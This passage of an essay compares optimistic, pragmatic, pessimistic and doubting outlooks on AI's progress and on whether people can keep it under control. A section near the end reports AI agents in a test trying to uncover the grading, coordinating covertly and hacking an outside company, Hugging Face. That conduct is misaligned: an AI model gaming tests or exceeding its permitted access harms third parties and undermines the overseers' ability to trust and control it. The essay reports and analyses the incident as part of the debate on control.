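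Kurzweil then extends the argument from computing to technology in general. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He reaches this figure by applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000 years.

He dated human-level AI by estimating that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per second per connection). He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined in about 2049. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves these dates by only a little more than three years.

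Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware was not enough. He preferred to develop the software by copying the design of the brain, using robots the size of blood cells to scan it from inside. He expected these robots by around 2030. According to Makridakis, he predicted in a 2005 book that computers would reach human intelligence around 2029 and that the Singularity would come by 2045. The Singularity is his name for technological change so fast and profound that it breaks the continuity of human history.

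### The case for abundance

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious about speed and more detailed about benefits. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which everything goes right, so it is partly a scenario. It starts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

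Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given problem, and what would hold progress back once intelligence was plentiful. The limits he lists include the speed of experiments, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, laws and habits, and physics. He therefore rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days. Kurzweil had imagined scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour. Amodei doubts that even 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because cells grow at their own pace and some experiments must wait for the results of others.

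Biology is his main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. Examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons:

- A small number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
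- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.
- Many don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

A tenfold increase in the rate of major discoveries would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei suggests this could prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The estimate depends on his claim that the rest of biology mostly follows from these discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half doesn't speed up, the field as a whole would move only 5.5 times as fast.

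Amodei is less confident about the economy. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. He puts the region's current figure at $2,000. Ignoring population growth, 20% a year would raise that to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so five years looks too short. He is least confident about politics and sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace.

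Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he calls these the two fundamental limits on human progress. He argues that AI's most significant use may be to speed up AI research, and that doing a decade of research in a year or a month would completely change the rate of progress. He describes a similar loop in which robots would build more robots, chip factories and data centres. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution.

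Leaders of AI companies have a commercial interest in such predictions, but their recent statements are not uniformly optimistic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI could combine very rapid growth with very high inequality, which might be hard to reverse. He still expects great benefits. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". This claim is bolder than the one in the earlier essay, which counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI rather than from the time of writing.

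### Expecting AI soon and expecting it to go well

None of the arguments about speed shows that the outcome will be good. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) separate the dispute over whether AI will transform society from the dispute over whether the outcome will be good, and argue that the first is more basic. They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists", whether those people hope for it or fear it.

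Debate organisers often paired Kurzweil, as the optimist, with the computer scientist Bill Joy, as the pessimist. Yet Kurzweil writes that he usually ended up defending Joy on the central question of whether dangerous technologies were feasible. When a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's fears because self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that progress was accelerating, so a century of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years. But he disagreed with Joy's remedy, which was to give up the most dangerous technologies.

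In 2026, some of the people with the shortest timelines are also among the most worried. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports a warning from Anthropic researchers that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also takes the prospect of self-improving AI seriously. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the race towards it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the car to stop (Häggström, 2026). Like the optimists, they believe AI could soon become extremely powerful, and they fear it for that reason.

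Optimists therefore need a further argument for why such powerful systems would be good for people. Kurzweil writes that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that nobody will be able to pull the plug. He remains hopeful because he expects people to merge with their machines, so that the new intelligence carries on human civilisation. He thinks superhuman minds will seem like devoted servants to people who choose not to merge. Kurzweil, Makridakis's leading optimist, therefore does not fit neatly into Makridakis's scheme.

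Kurzweil's curves measure how much computing people can buy, so they do not support this part of his case, which depends on what the resulting minds will want. A machine could descend from human designs and still have no interest in serving humans, just as a person can reject their parents' values.

Amodei argues instead that good outcomes depend on what people do. He thinks most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks, and that only the risks stand between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes the dangers at length but says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects comparing AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because builders and governments can change the odds.

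This makes his optimism conditional. Someone who agrees with everything he says about curing disease could still be a pessimist if they expect companies and governments to choose badly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, saying that Altman is trying to reassure people that everything will be fine when by default it will not be. Altman does list conditions, including good governance and solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people really want. He and Mowshowitz disagree about how likely people are to meet those conditions.

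### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The optimists' timetable depends heavily on AI helping to build better AI. Amodei reports that AI models could at first hardly produce one coherent line of code, but that within four years they were doing most of the coding at the major AI companies. He also points to scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computing power used to build a model and its abilities. He writes that more than ten years of evidence support these laws, and that one or two more years of the same progress would probably produce powerful AI.

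By September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought that AI progress had accelerated sharply over the previous few months, partly because AI was becoming more able to help build its successors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*). He says that this self-improvement is "starting to happen" across the industry, but not yet in fully autonomous form (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Amodei has access to evidence that outsiders lack, but his statements can't replace an independent measurement.

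Even if AI writes most of a company's code, research may speed up much less than coding does. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous. The project then takes half as long, and no further improvement in coding can shorten it. The speed of research would depend on how long it takes to choose problems, run large experiments and interpret results. Amodei reasons the same way about biology, and the argument applies to AI research too.

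Measures based on task length need similar care. The median superforecaster expects that by 2028 an AI will complete eight-hour tasks on METR's benchmark with 80% success, which would be a major advance. But if a week-long project consisted of five such tasks and failures were independent, that AI would complete all five only 33% of the time. People or other AI systems would have to catch and correct its mistakes. Success on software tasks is also weak evidence that a model can decide which research is worth doing.

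Economists have found that research tends to become harder over time. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years across many fields. At that rate, research effort must grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. This is evidence against Kurzweil's assumption that a given amount of effort always adds the same amount of knowledge.

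This does not rule out a large acceleration, because companies could add copies of an AI researcher much faster than 5.5% a year. But if research gets harder because people have already found the easier ideas, faster research will use up the remaining easy ones sooner. At ten times the historical pace, research productivity would halve in little more than a year. A runaway loop therefore requires each generation of AI to add research ability faster than the problems get harder. The reported speed-up is consistent with either such a loop or a burst of progress that later fades.

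Fisher and Severini describe two other things that might slow progress. A part of the economy that advances slowly can hold back others that depend on it. And AI that learns mainly by imitating people may struggle to surpass them in work where success is hard to measure, such as management or design. This second problem affects AI research less than many other kinds of work, because researchers can test whether a new model performs better.

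### How earlier predictions turned out

Optimists have often predicted correctly what machines would do but misjudged the timing badly. In 1958 the American scholar Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the champion in 1997, which was 29 years after Simon's deadline. Makridakis, who takes the prediction from a history of AI, miscounts the delay as 21 years.

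In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The latest AI Impacts survey gives a forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, 57 years after Simon's deadline. Success at chess turned out to be a poor guide to this larger goal. Deep Blue won by examining huge numbers of moves and could not learn, so its methods were of little use for most other work.

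Extrapolating from a curve has been no safer than relying on intuition. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration based on how quickly coal output was doubling, and he later extended it to human thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen. Kurzweil's argument is very similar, although he had more data and a better explanation for the trend.

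Kurzweil's date of 2029 is three years away and looks much less eccentric than it once did. AI researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence was 32 years later than his in a 2016 survey, but only 13 years later in a 2024 survey. In June 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI was likely after one or two more years of scaling, which would be slightly before 2029. But the LEAP panel's median expert still expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, so most experts would be surprised if Kurzweil were right.

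Some of the agreement with Kurzweil may result from his influence. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 26 of 60 participants expected AGI before 2030. Makridakis suggests that Kurzweil's predictions may have influenced such answers, and Fisher and Severini raise the same doubt about later surveys that drew many of their respondents from similar meetings. Forecasts that share an origin provide less support than the same number of independent ones.

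Kurzweil's predictions about how AI would develop have a mixed record. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and he mentioned large neural networks trained on language as one possible route, which is roughly how today's language models came about. But he thought copying the brain's design was more promising, and he expected complete maps of the human brain by around 2030. Amodei thinks that copying a person's mind into software will probably take more than 5 to 10 years even after powerful AI arrives. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, that will support Kurzweil's argument about cheap computing much more than his argument about brains.

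More recent predictions are harder to score. Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", but he did not say what would count as novel. Amodei's "as early as 2026" was only the earliest date he thought possible, so a later arrival would not prove him wrong.

### Whether the curve will continue

Past growth does not show what caused it or guarantee that it will continue. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, argues that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one very large S-curve for an endless exponential.

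The early part of an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. In the standard mathematical version, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% lower than at the start, and at 10% it is 10% lower. Ordinary variation in the data could easily hide such small changes, so a good fit to past data does little to show which curve growth is following.

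Kurzweil replies that each technology has its limits, but that the sequence of technologies is not close to a limit. Rabbits in a new country multiply until they run out of food, but he argues that technology depends on better tools and new ideas, and that each generation of tools makes the next easier to develop. He accepts that matter and energy set an ultimate limit on computing but does not expect computing to approach it this century. According to Fisher and Severini, he said in his exchange with Modis that they disagreed only about how long the curve would take to level off.

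That reply drops the claim of endless growth, but the forecast could still be right, because AI could far exceed human ability long before progress stops. People who predict limits can also be wrong about where those limits are. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. Kurzweil's argument still requires a new method to arrive whenever progress with an old one slows. Four earlier transitions in computing are encouraging, but they are a small sample, and they concern the cost of calculation rather than intelligence.

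Even if the curve continues, more computing could produce better weapons and surveillance as easily as better medicine. Amodei replies that medicine has an unusually good record, because people generally use new drugs once they exist. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, although drugs with strong effects can move faster. A typical drug that AI discovered in 2029 would therefore reach patients in 2036 or 2037. His prediction of cures within 5 to 10 years depends on much faster approval, so he wants regulators to prepare for it now.

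## The pragmatic outlook

Pragmatists expect laws, habits and organisations to slow the spread of AI, as they did with electricity and computers. They consider such delays normal and think the slower pace gives people time to stay in charge. Amodei, by contrast, treats slow drug approval as a problem that regulators should fix before powerful AI arrives.

### The outlook in 2017

Makridakis named only three pragmatists in 2017. One of them, the technology journalist John Markoff, divided AI research into attempts to duplicate human intelligence and attempts to augment it by using computers to help people make better decisions. Augmentation keeps people in charge of decisions, but it does not necessarily protect their jobs. If software lets each accountant serve twice as many clients and the number of clients stays the same, half the accountants will lose their jobs, even though every client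 still has a human accountant.

The other two were the physicist Michio Kaku and Sam Altman. According to Makridakis, they believed people could control AI through effective regulation and OpenAI, then a young non-profit that had promised to share its research. OpenAI, which Altman heads, is now a leading AI company and keeps its most capable models closed. Altman's later predictions of abundance also place him among the optimists, but the two types overlap, so he may not have changed his mind.

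Makridakis also writes that the pragmatists, as a group, propose a last resort of putting a chip in every thinking machine that could disable it in an emergency. This would work only if someone noticed the danger in time, and it would not stop a copy of the program running on another computer.

### From invention to changed organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the outlook much further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can be important. They see AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. People keep control in the future they describe, unlike in Webb's "pragmatic" scenario.

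In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan follows one example through four stages. The first is the invention of large language models. Companies then turn the invention into products, such as AI code editors, which individuals adopt to make simple apps for themselves. In the last stage, people and organisations adapt to the technology more deeply, which he illustrates with "extreme personalization".

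Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require AI research to slow down. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that each later stage has its own speed limits, which a better model does not remove.

The first of these limits is reliability. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop: better software can handle more realistic driving, which provides better data. That loop has taken more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little.

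Good test results can hide poor reliability. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The test data included these prescriptions, but a warning is useful only before the doctor has acted.

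Adoption takes time even when a product works. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. That use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The estimates imply that people got about 25% more done in each hour they worked with AI, but they used it for so few hours that the overall gain was small.

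Changing an organisation takes longest. The economist Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers.

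One objection is that AI reaches people through devices they already own, whereas factories had to install electrical equipment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that giving people access to a technology is different from getting them to use it well. They concede that instant access has probably made AI spread slightly faster, but think it mainly makes the change feel faster, because people have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear about it.

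A harder objection is that new companies can build themselves around AI from the start, so they do not have to reorganise. AI companies are the clearest case, since AI already writes most of the code at some of them. Invention could therefore accelerate long before hospitals or law firms change. For this reason, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, regards self-improving AI as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system cannot overcome outside obstacles, such as the need for real-world experiments, by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

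### What the adoption figures show

About 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the US Census Bureau. If the share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of firms will use AI by early 2031.

However, new technologies usually spread along an S-curve. On a standard S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. Among firms, this ratio rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in those eight months, or by about 28%. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by the end of 2029 and 90% by about 2035. These estimates are rough because they rely on two rounded figures.

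Adoption by 90% of firms in 2035 would come only 13 years after the release of ChatGPT, which is fast compared with electricity. The Census figures alone therefore give little support to the claim that AI's effects will take decades. But the Census question counts a firm where one employee uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable depends mostly on how long firms take to get from that first chatbot to rebuilding the business, which the question does not measure.

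Research on software developers gives better evidence about the later stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If both percentages apply to the same developers, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 divided by 1.3).

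Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, because most of the gain disappears between writing code and getting people to use the product. Other possible explanations are that some of the extra code has little value, that some of it improves existing products rather than creating new ones, and that some releases will come later. If releases and downloads catch up within a year or two, the delay will have been much shorter than the pragmatists expect.

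Companies can sometimes remove an obstacle quickly with one good design decision. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a system that selects the right model automatically, and use rose sharply. The *Guide* treats this as evidence that products matter as much as capabilities.

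Slow adoption so far also doesn't prove that AI will remain a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A new species might also spread slowly at first, so its early pace would be a poor guide to what it could eventually do.

### How people would stay in control

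Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, so that safety does not depend entirely on their goals.

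Pragmatists prefer methods from engineering and computer security to having a person approve every decision. If every decision needed approval, either reviewers would start approving everything automatically or companies would lose business to competitors that skipped the review. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and automatic circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a system receives only the access it needs, so an AI that books travel could not open payroll records.

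They expect this kind of supervision to become a growing part of human work. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Much of the new work would be telling AI exactly what to do and checking that it has done it. Many factory workers already monitor and program machines instead of making things by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to want control over their AI because unreliable AI is bad for business. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, became the leading developer of self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that social media companies faced no such pressure, because harm from a news feed is much harder to prove than harm from a car. Market pressure is therefore a strong safeguard only where victims can identify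 what harmed them. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation where market pressure is too weak. They exclude military AI from their analysis, although competition there could be especially dangerous.

Their overall policy is resilience, which means limiting the damage from unpredictable shocks. Some of their proposals would help in almost any future, including early warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They would also defend the likely targets of attacks rather than rely on AI models to refuse harmful requests. A model that drafts a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can still block the fraud.

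They oppose nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, for example by requiring licences or banning open models, which anyone can download. If everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw can affect everyone. They concede that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. According to the law journal Jotwell, their argument does not extend to laws against AI's present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

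### What became of the chess teams

In 2017, chess was the pragmatists' main example of people staying ahead by working with computers. Makridakis wrote that the world champion was neither a human nor a computer but "humans using laptop computers". He must have meant the strongest players, since people compete for the official title without computers.

Human-machine chess teams did not keep their advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share the pragmatists' hope that AI will augment people, write that the human in such a team now has almost no better option than to defer to the machine.

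A human partner affects the result only by overruling the computer. If a good intervention helps as much as a bad one hurts, overruling the computer helps only when the human is right more than half the time. Suppose a player overrules a weak program ten times and is right seven times. The good decisions outnumber the bad ones by four. With a much stronger program, the same player might be right only once in ten, and the bad decisions would outnumber the good ones by eight. The team would do better if the player never intervened, but then the player would contribute nothing.

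Augmentation lasts only while people know something the machine doesn't, or judge some things better, and can tell when they do. Chess gives them little chance of this because the rules never change, both sides can see the whole board, and the winner is clear. By contrast, a doctor may know that a patient won't take a certain drug, and a lawyer may know what a client really wants. Makridakis himself asked whether success at games with fixed rules would carry over to real life, where the rules can change.

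Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards very fast calculation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that forecasting depends so much on chance that good human teams are already close to the best possible result. Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to give people the best possible forecasting ability. The *Guide* answers that human ability also depends on tools and training, so people can improve as their tools do.

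The forecasting prediction is a useful test because elections have clear results. The persuasion prediction is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor do not count experiments in which people give a small sum to charity, because people often do so willingly, so an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute their prediction. An experiment that persuaded people to do themselves serious harm would be unethical.

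They also argue that it isn't useful to call AI more intelligent than people who have its help. That is almost true by definition, because a person can always match the machine by accepting its answer. But a person who accepts every answer has no real control over the result. In chess, people who insist on making the decisions lose to those who let the computer decide. If business comes to resemble chess, competition will push companies to hand over decisions, and they will keep human supervision only where the law requires it or where its safety benefits outweigh the cost.

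### AI agents that broke out of their tests

In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out series of actions with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. They were taking a cybersecurity test and were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading it. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and divided the work. Some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

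These events are a serious problem for the claim that control is easy. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in the *Guide* that controlling AI without relying on its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the agents harmed another company during a test, before any customer could have used them in that form.

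The earlier essay argued that a system that took instructions too literally would fail in low-stakes settings, and that its developers would shut it down and redesign it. This safeguard works only if the low-stakes setting is properly sealed off. Market pressure is also weaker when the failure harms an outsider. Hugging Face, for example, suffered the attack although it did not help design the test.

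Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, reply that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They agree with computer security specialists that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions. But they add that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem", and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in better methods. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also call for more research, tools that make existing methods easier to use, and standards that make companies adopt them.

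Their reply is reasonable as an account of this attack, since an agent that gets past weak security provides little evidence about whether it could get past strong security. But their claim has weakened significantly, from "not particularly hard" to "possible with enough investment". Kapoor and Narayanan now describe themselves as cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's abilities.

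The reply also creates a difficulty for their wider theory. They expect organisations to be slow to adopt new technology, and safety methods are technology too. If a leading AI company failed to use precautions that already existed, others may take years to adopt them. Slow adoption can protect society by delaying the use of dangerous AI, but it also leaves society at risk while AI that is already running lacks safeguards.

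Some pragmatists see such accidents as useful. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Although no attacker was behind the worm, it led government and industry to prepare for deliberate attacks. On this view, early accidents can build resilience, provided they are small enough to recover from and people learn from them before a larger one occurs.

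### Optimists and pragmatists compared

| | Optimists | Pragmatists |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Powerful AI within years, followed by decades' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years | Methods may improve quickly, but the largest effects on society take decades |
| Mechanism | AI speeds up research, including research on AI | People turn AI into products, adopt them and reorganise their work |
| Role of people | Set the conditions and share the benefits, or merge with machines (Kurzweil) | Specify, supervise and limit what AI does |
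| Policy | Prepare institutions for rapid progress, share the gains and manage the dangers | Build resilience, regulate uses of AI and keep access to it wide |
| What would prove them wrong | Powerful AI exists for ten years and medicine advances no faster than before | AI transforms large parts of the economy within a few years, or escapes well-designed controls |

Optimists and pragmatists disagree less about speed than they seem to, because optimists forecast when powerful AI will arrive and pragmatists forecast how long organisations will take to adapt to it. Powerful AI could arrive in 2028, as some optimists expect, while most organisations take until 2050 to adapt. Amodei accepts many of the limits that pragmatists describe, but thinks a large supply of intelligence would overcome many of them within a decade.

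Optimists and pragmatists disagree more about how AI will progress. Optimists expect that if AI can do most of the work of improving AI, each advance will make the next one easier. Pragmatists think most of the difficulty lies outside the laboratory, in places where a better model helps only a little.

Optimists and pragmatists also want some of the same policies, such as regulation that helps useful technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a 2000 US law encouraged online commerce by making electronic signatures valid, and that clear federal rules in 2016 led to rapid growth in the use of small drones. Optimists and pragmatists differ more on the role of people. Altman and Amodei can imagine AI doing most of today's work while people find other sources of income and purpose, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of people's work.

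Neither outlook will be easy to refute soon. Optimists can say that truly powerful AI has not arrived yet, and the *Guide* says a new breakthrough should not make readers doubt the pragmatic view, because that view concerns AI's effects rather than its capabilities. The best tests therefore measure what happens after a capability exists. If AI can do most of a profession's work but output per worker hardly changes for ten years, the optimists' timetable will have failed. The pragmatists' timetable will have failed if output in several large industries doubles within three years of such an advance.

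Earlier signs could also favour one side. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Such success would strengthen the optimists' case on capability, but it would count against the pragmatists only if the finished software also reached users much faster. The clearest evidence against the pragmatists on control would be an agent that escaped even though its developers had correctly applied the best known precautions.

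## Pessimists, doubters and the points that divide the four outlooks

Pessimists expect the pragmatists' safeguards to fail once AI is much more capable than the people supervising it. Doubters think this dispute is premature, because they see no sign that today's methods will produce AI that capable.

### The pessimists' case

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* magazine that people could lose control without any machine rebelling. As society's problems become more complex and machines more intelligent, he argued, people will let machines make the important decisions because machines will make them better. Eventually, as Makridakis summarises the argument, people will depend on the machines and be afraid to make their own choices. This has already happened on a small scale in chess teams, where human players now do best by deferring to the computer.

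The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more abrupt danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used expert surveys to argue that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century, and he thought superintelligence might follow soon after. One reason is that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons, as Fisher and Severini note, so a machine that reasoned as well as a person might also reason far faster. If its goals did not include people's survival, it could destroy them without any hostility.

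Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the AI boom of the 2010s, left Google in May 2023 because of his fears about AI. That month, he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed a public statement from the Center for AI Safety that warned of the risk of extinction from AI. Their signatures show that they take this risk seriously, but not how likely they think it is. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists differ in disposition rather than on technical matters, and he attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

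*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. He compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it that way for a century or more while the system rewrote itself. People can usually repair the damage when other software fails, he argues, but they could not recover from extinction.

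Small risks do add up over such a long period. If a system had a 1% chance of catastrophic failure each year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, people would have to keep the annual risk to about 0.1%. But these figures assume the risk stays constant. If it started at 1% and people halved it every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore strong against anyone who promises permanent safety, but weaker against those who expect safety methods to improve faster than the dangers grow.

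### The doubters' case

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that formal rules cannot capture human intelligence and expertise. He considered AI a fad promoted by the computer industry. Makridakis also describes a later argument that a program following an algorithm can never produce a creative breakthrough, because such a breakthrough has to break the existing rules.

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could be intelligent at all. According to Fisher and Severini, John Searle and Colin McGinn hold that intelligence comes only from biological evolution and may depend on features that no machine can have. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts long-term forecasts, so he limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years.

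Yann LeCun accepts that machines could match people but thinks large language models, which generate text by predicting one small piece at a time, will not. Sarma and colleagues report his argument that these models lack a model of how the world works, any sensory experience and the ability to plan. He wants to replace them with systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world. Such a system might learn that a dropped glass usually breaks without predicting where every fragment will land.

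Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has broader doubts about how far deep learning (training large neural networks on data) can go. LeCun's proposed systems would also use deep learning, so they could fail for the reasons Marcus gives even if LeCun is right about language models.

A more practical doubt is whether developers will run out of training data. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Models can also learn from text written by other models, but Fisher and Severini point to research on "model collapse", in which models trained this way increasingly repeat themselves. It is still unclear whether developers can produce artificial data good enough to avoid this problem.

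### Which doubts still stand

Makridakis wrote in 2017 that the doubters' criticisms might have been valid in the last century but could not stand against newer developments. Dreyfus deserves more credit, because he was largely right about the method of his day, in which programmers wrote down rules for machines to follow. Today's systems learn from examples instead, which is what one would expect if rules cannot capture expertise. In 1990 a neural network could already read handwritten digits, although people write them in far too many ways for a programmer to list. Dreyfus was wrong, however, to conclude that machines would not get far by any other method.

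In 2016, the program AlphaGo cast doubt on the claim that algorithms can never be creative by beating a champion at the board game Go. Human players tend to maximise the territory they hold, whereas AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, and some observers expected it to revolutionise how people play. Sarma and colleagues describe a narrower doubt that remains open. If AGI needs a new kind of architecture, current systems may be unable to invent it, so progress would still depend on human researchers.

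Many doubts about what language models can do are also out of date. On a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. By 2024, several models had scored over 86%, close to the 90% that human experts score. Part of that gain may come from memorization. GPT-4 could correctly guess missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests that the test questions had been in its training data. But models have also improved on tests that researchers designed to prevent memorization from helping. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on the harder second version.

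Doubters can reply that a model may have learned how one family of puzzles works without being able to reason more generally. Sarma and colleagues think this is possible. But a doubter who answers every new result by naming a harder test eventually makes a claim that no result could refute. It would be more useful to say in advance which achievement would change their mind.

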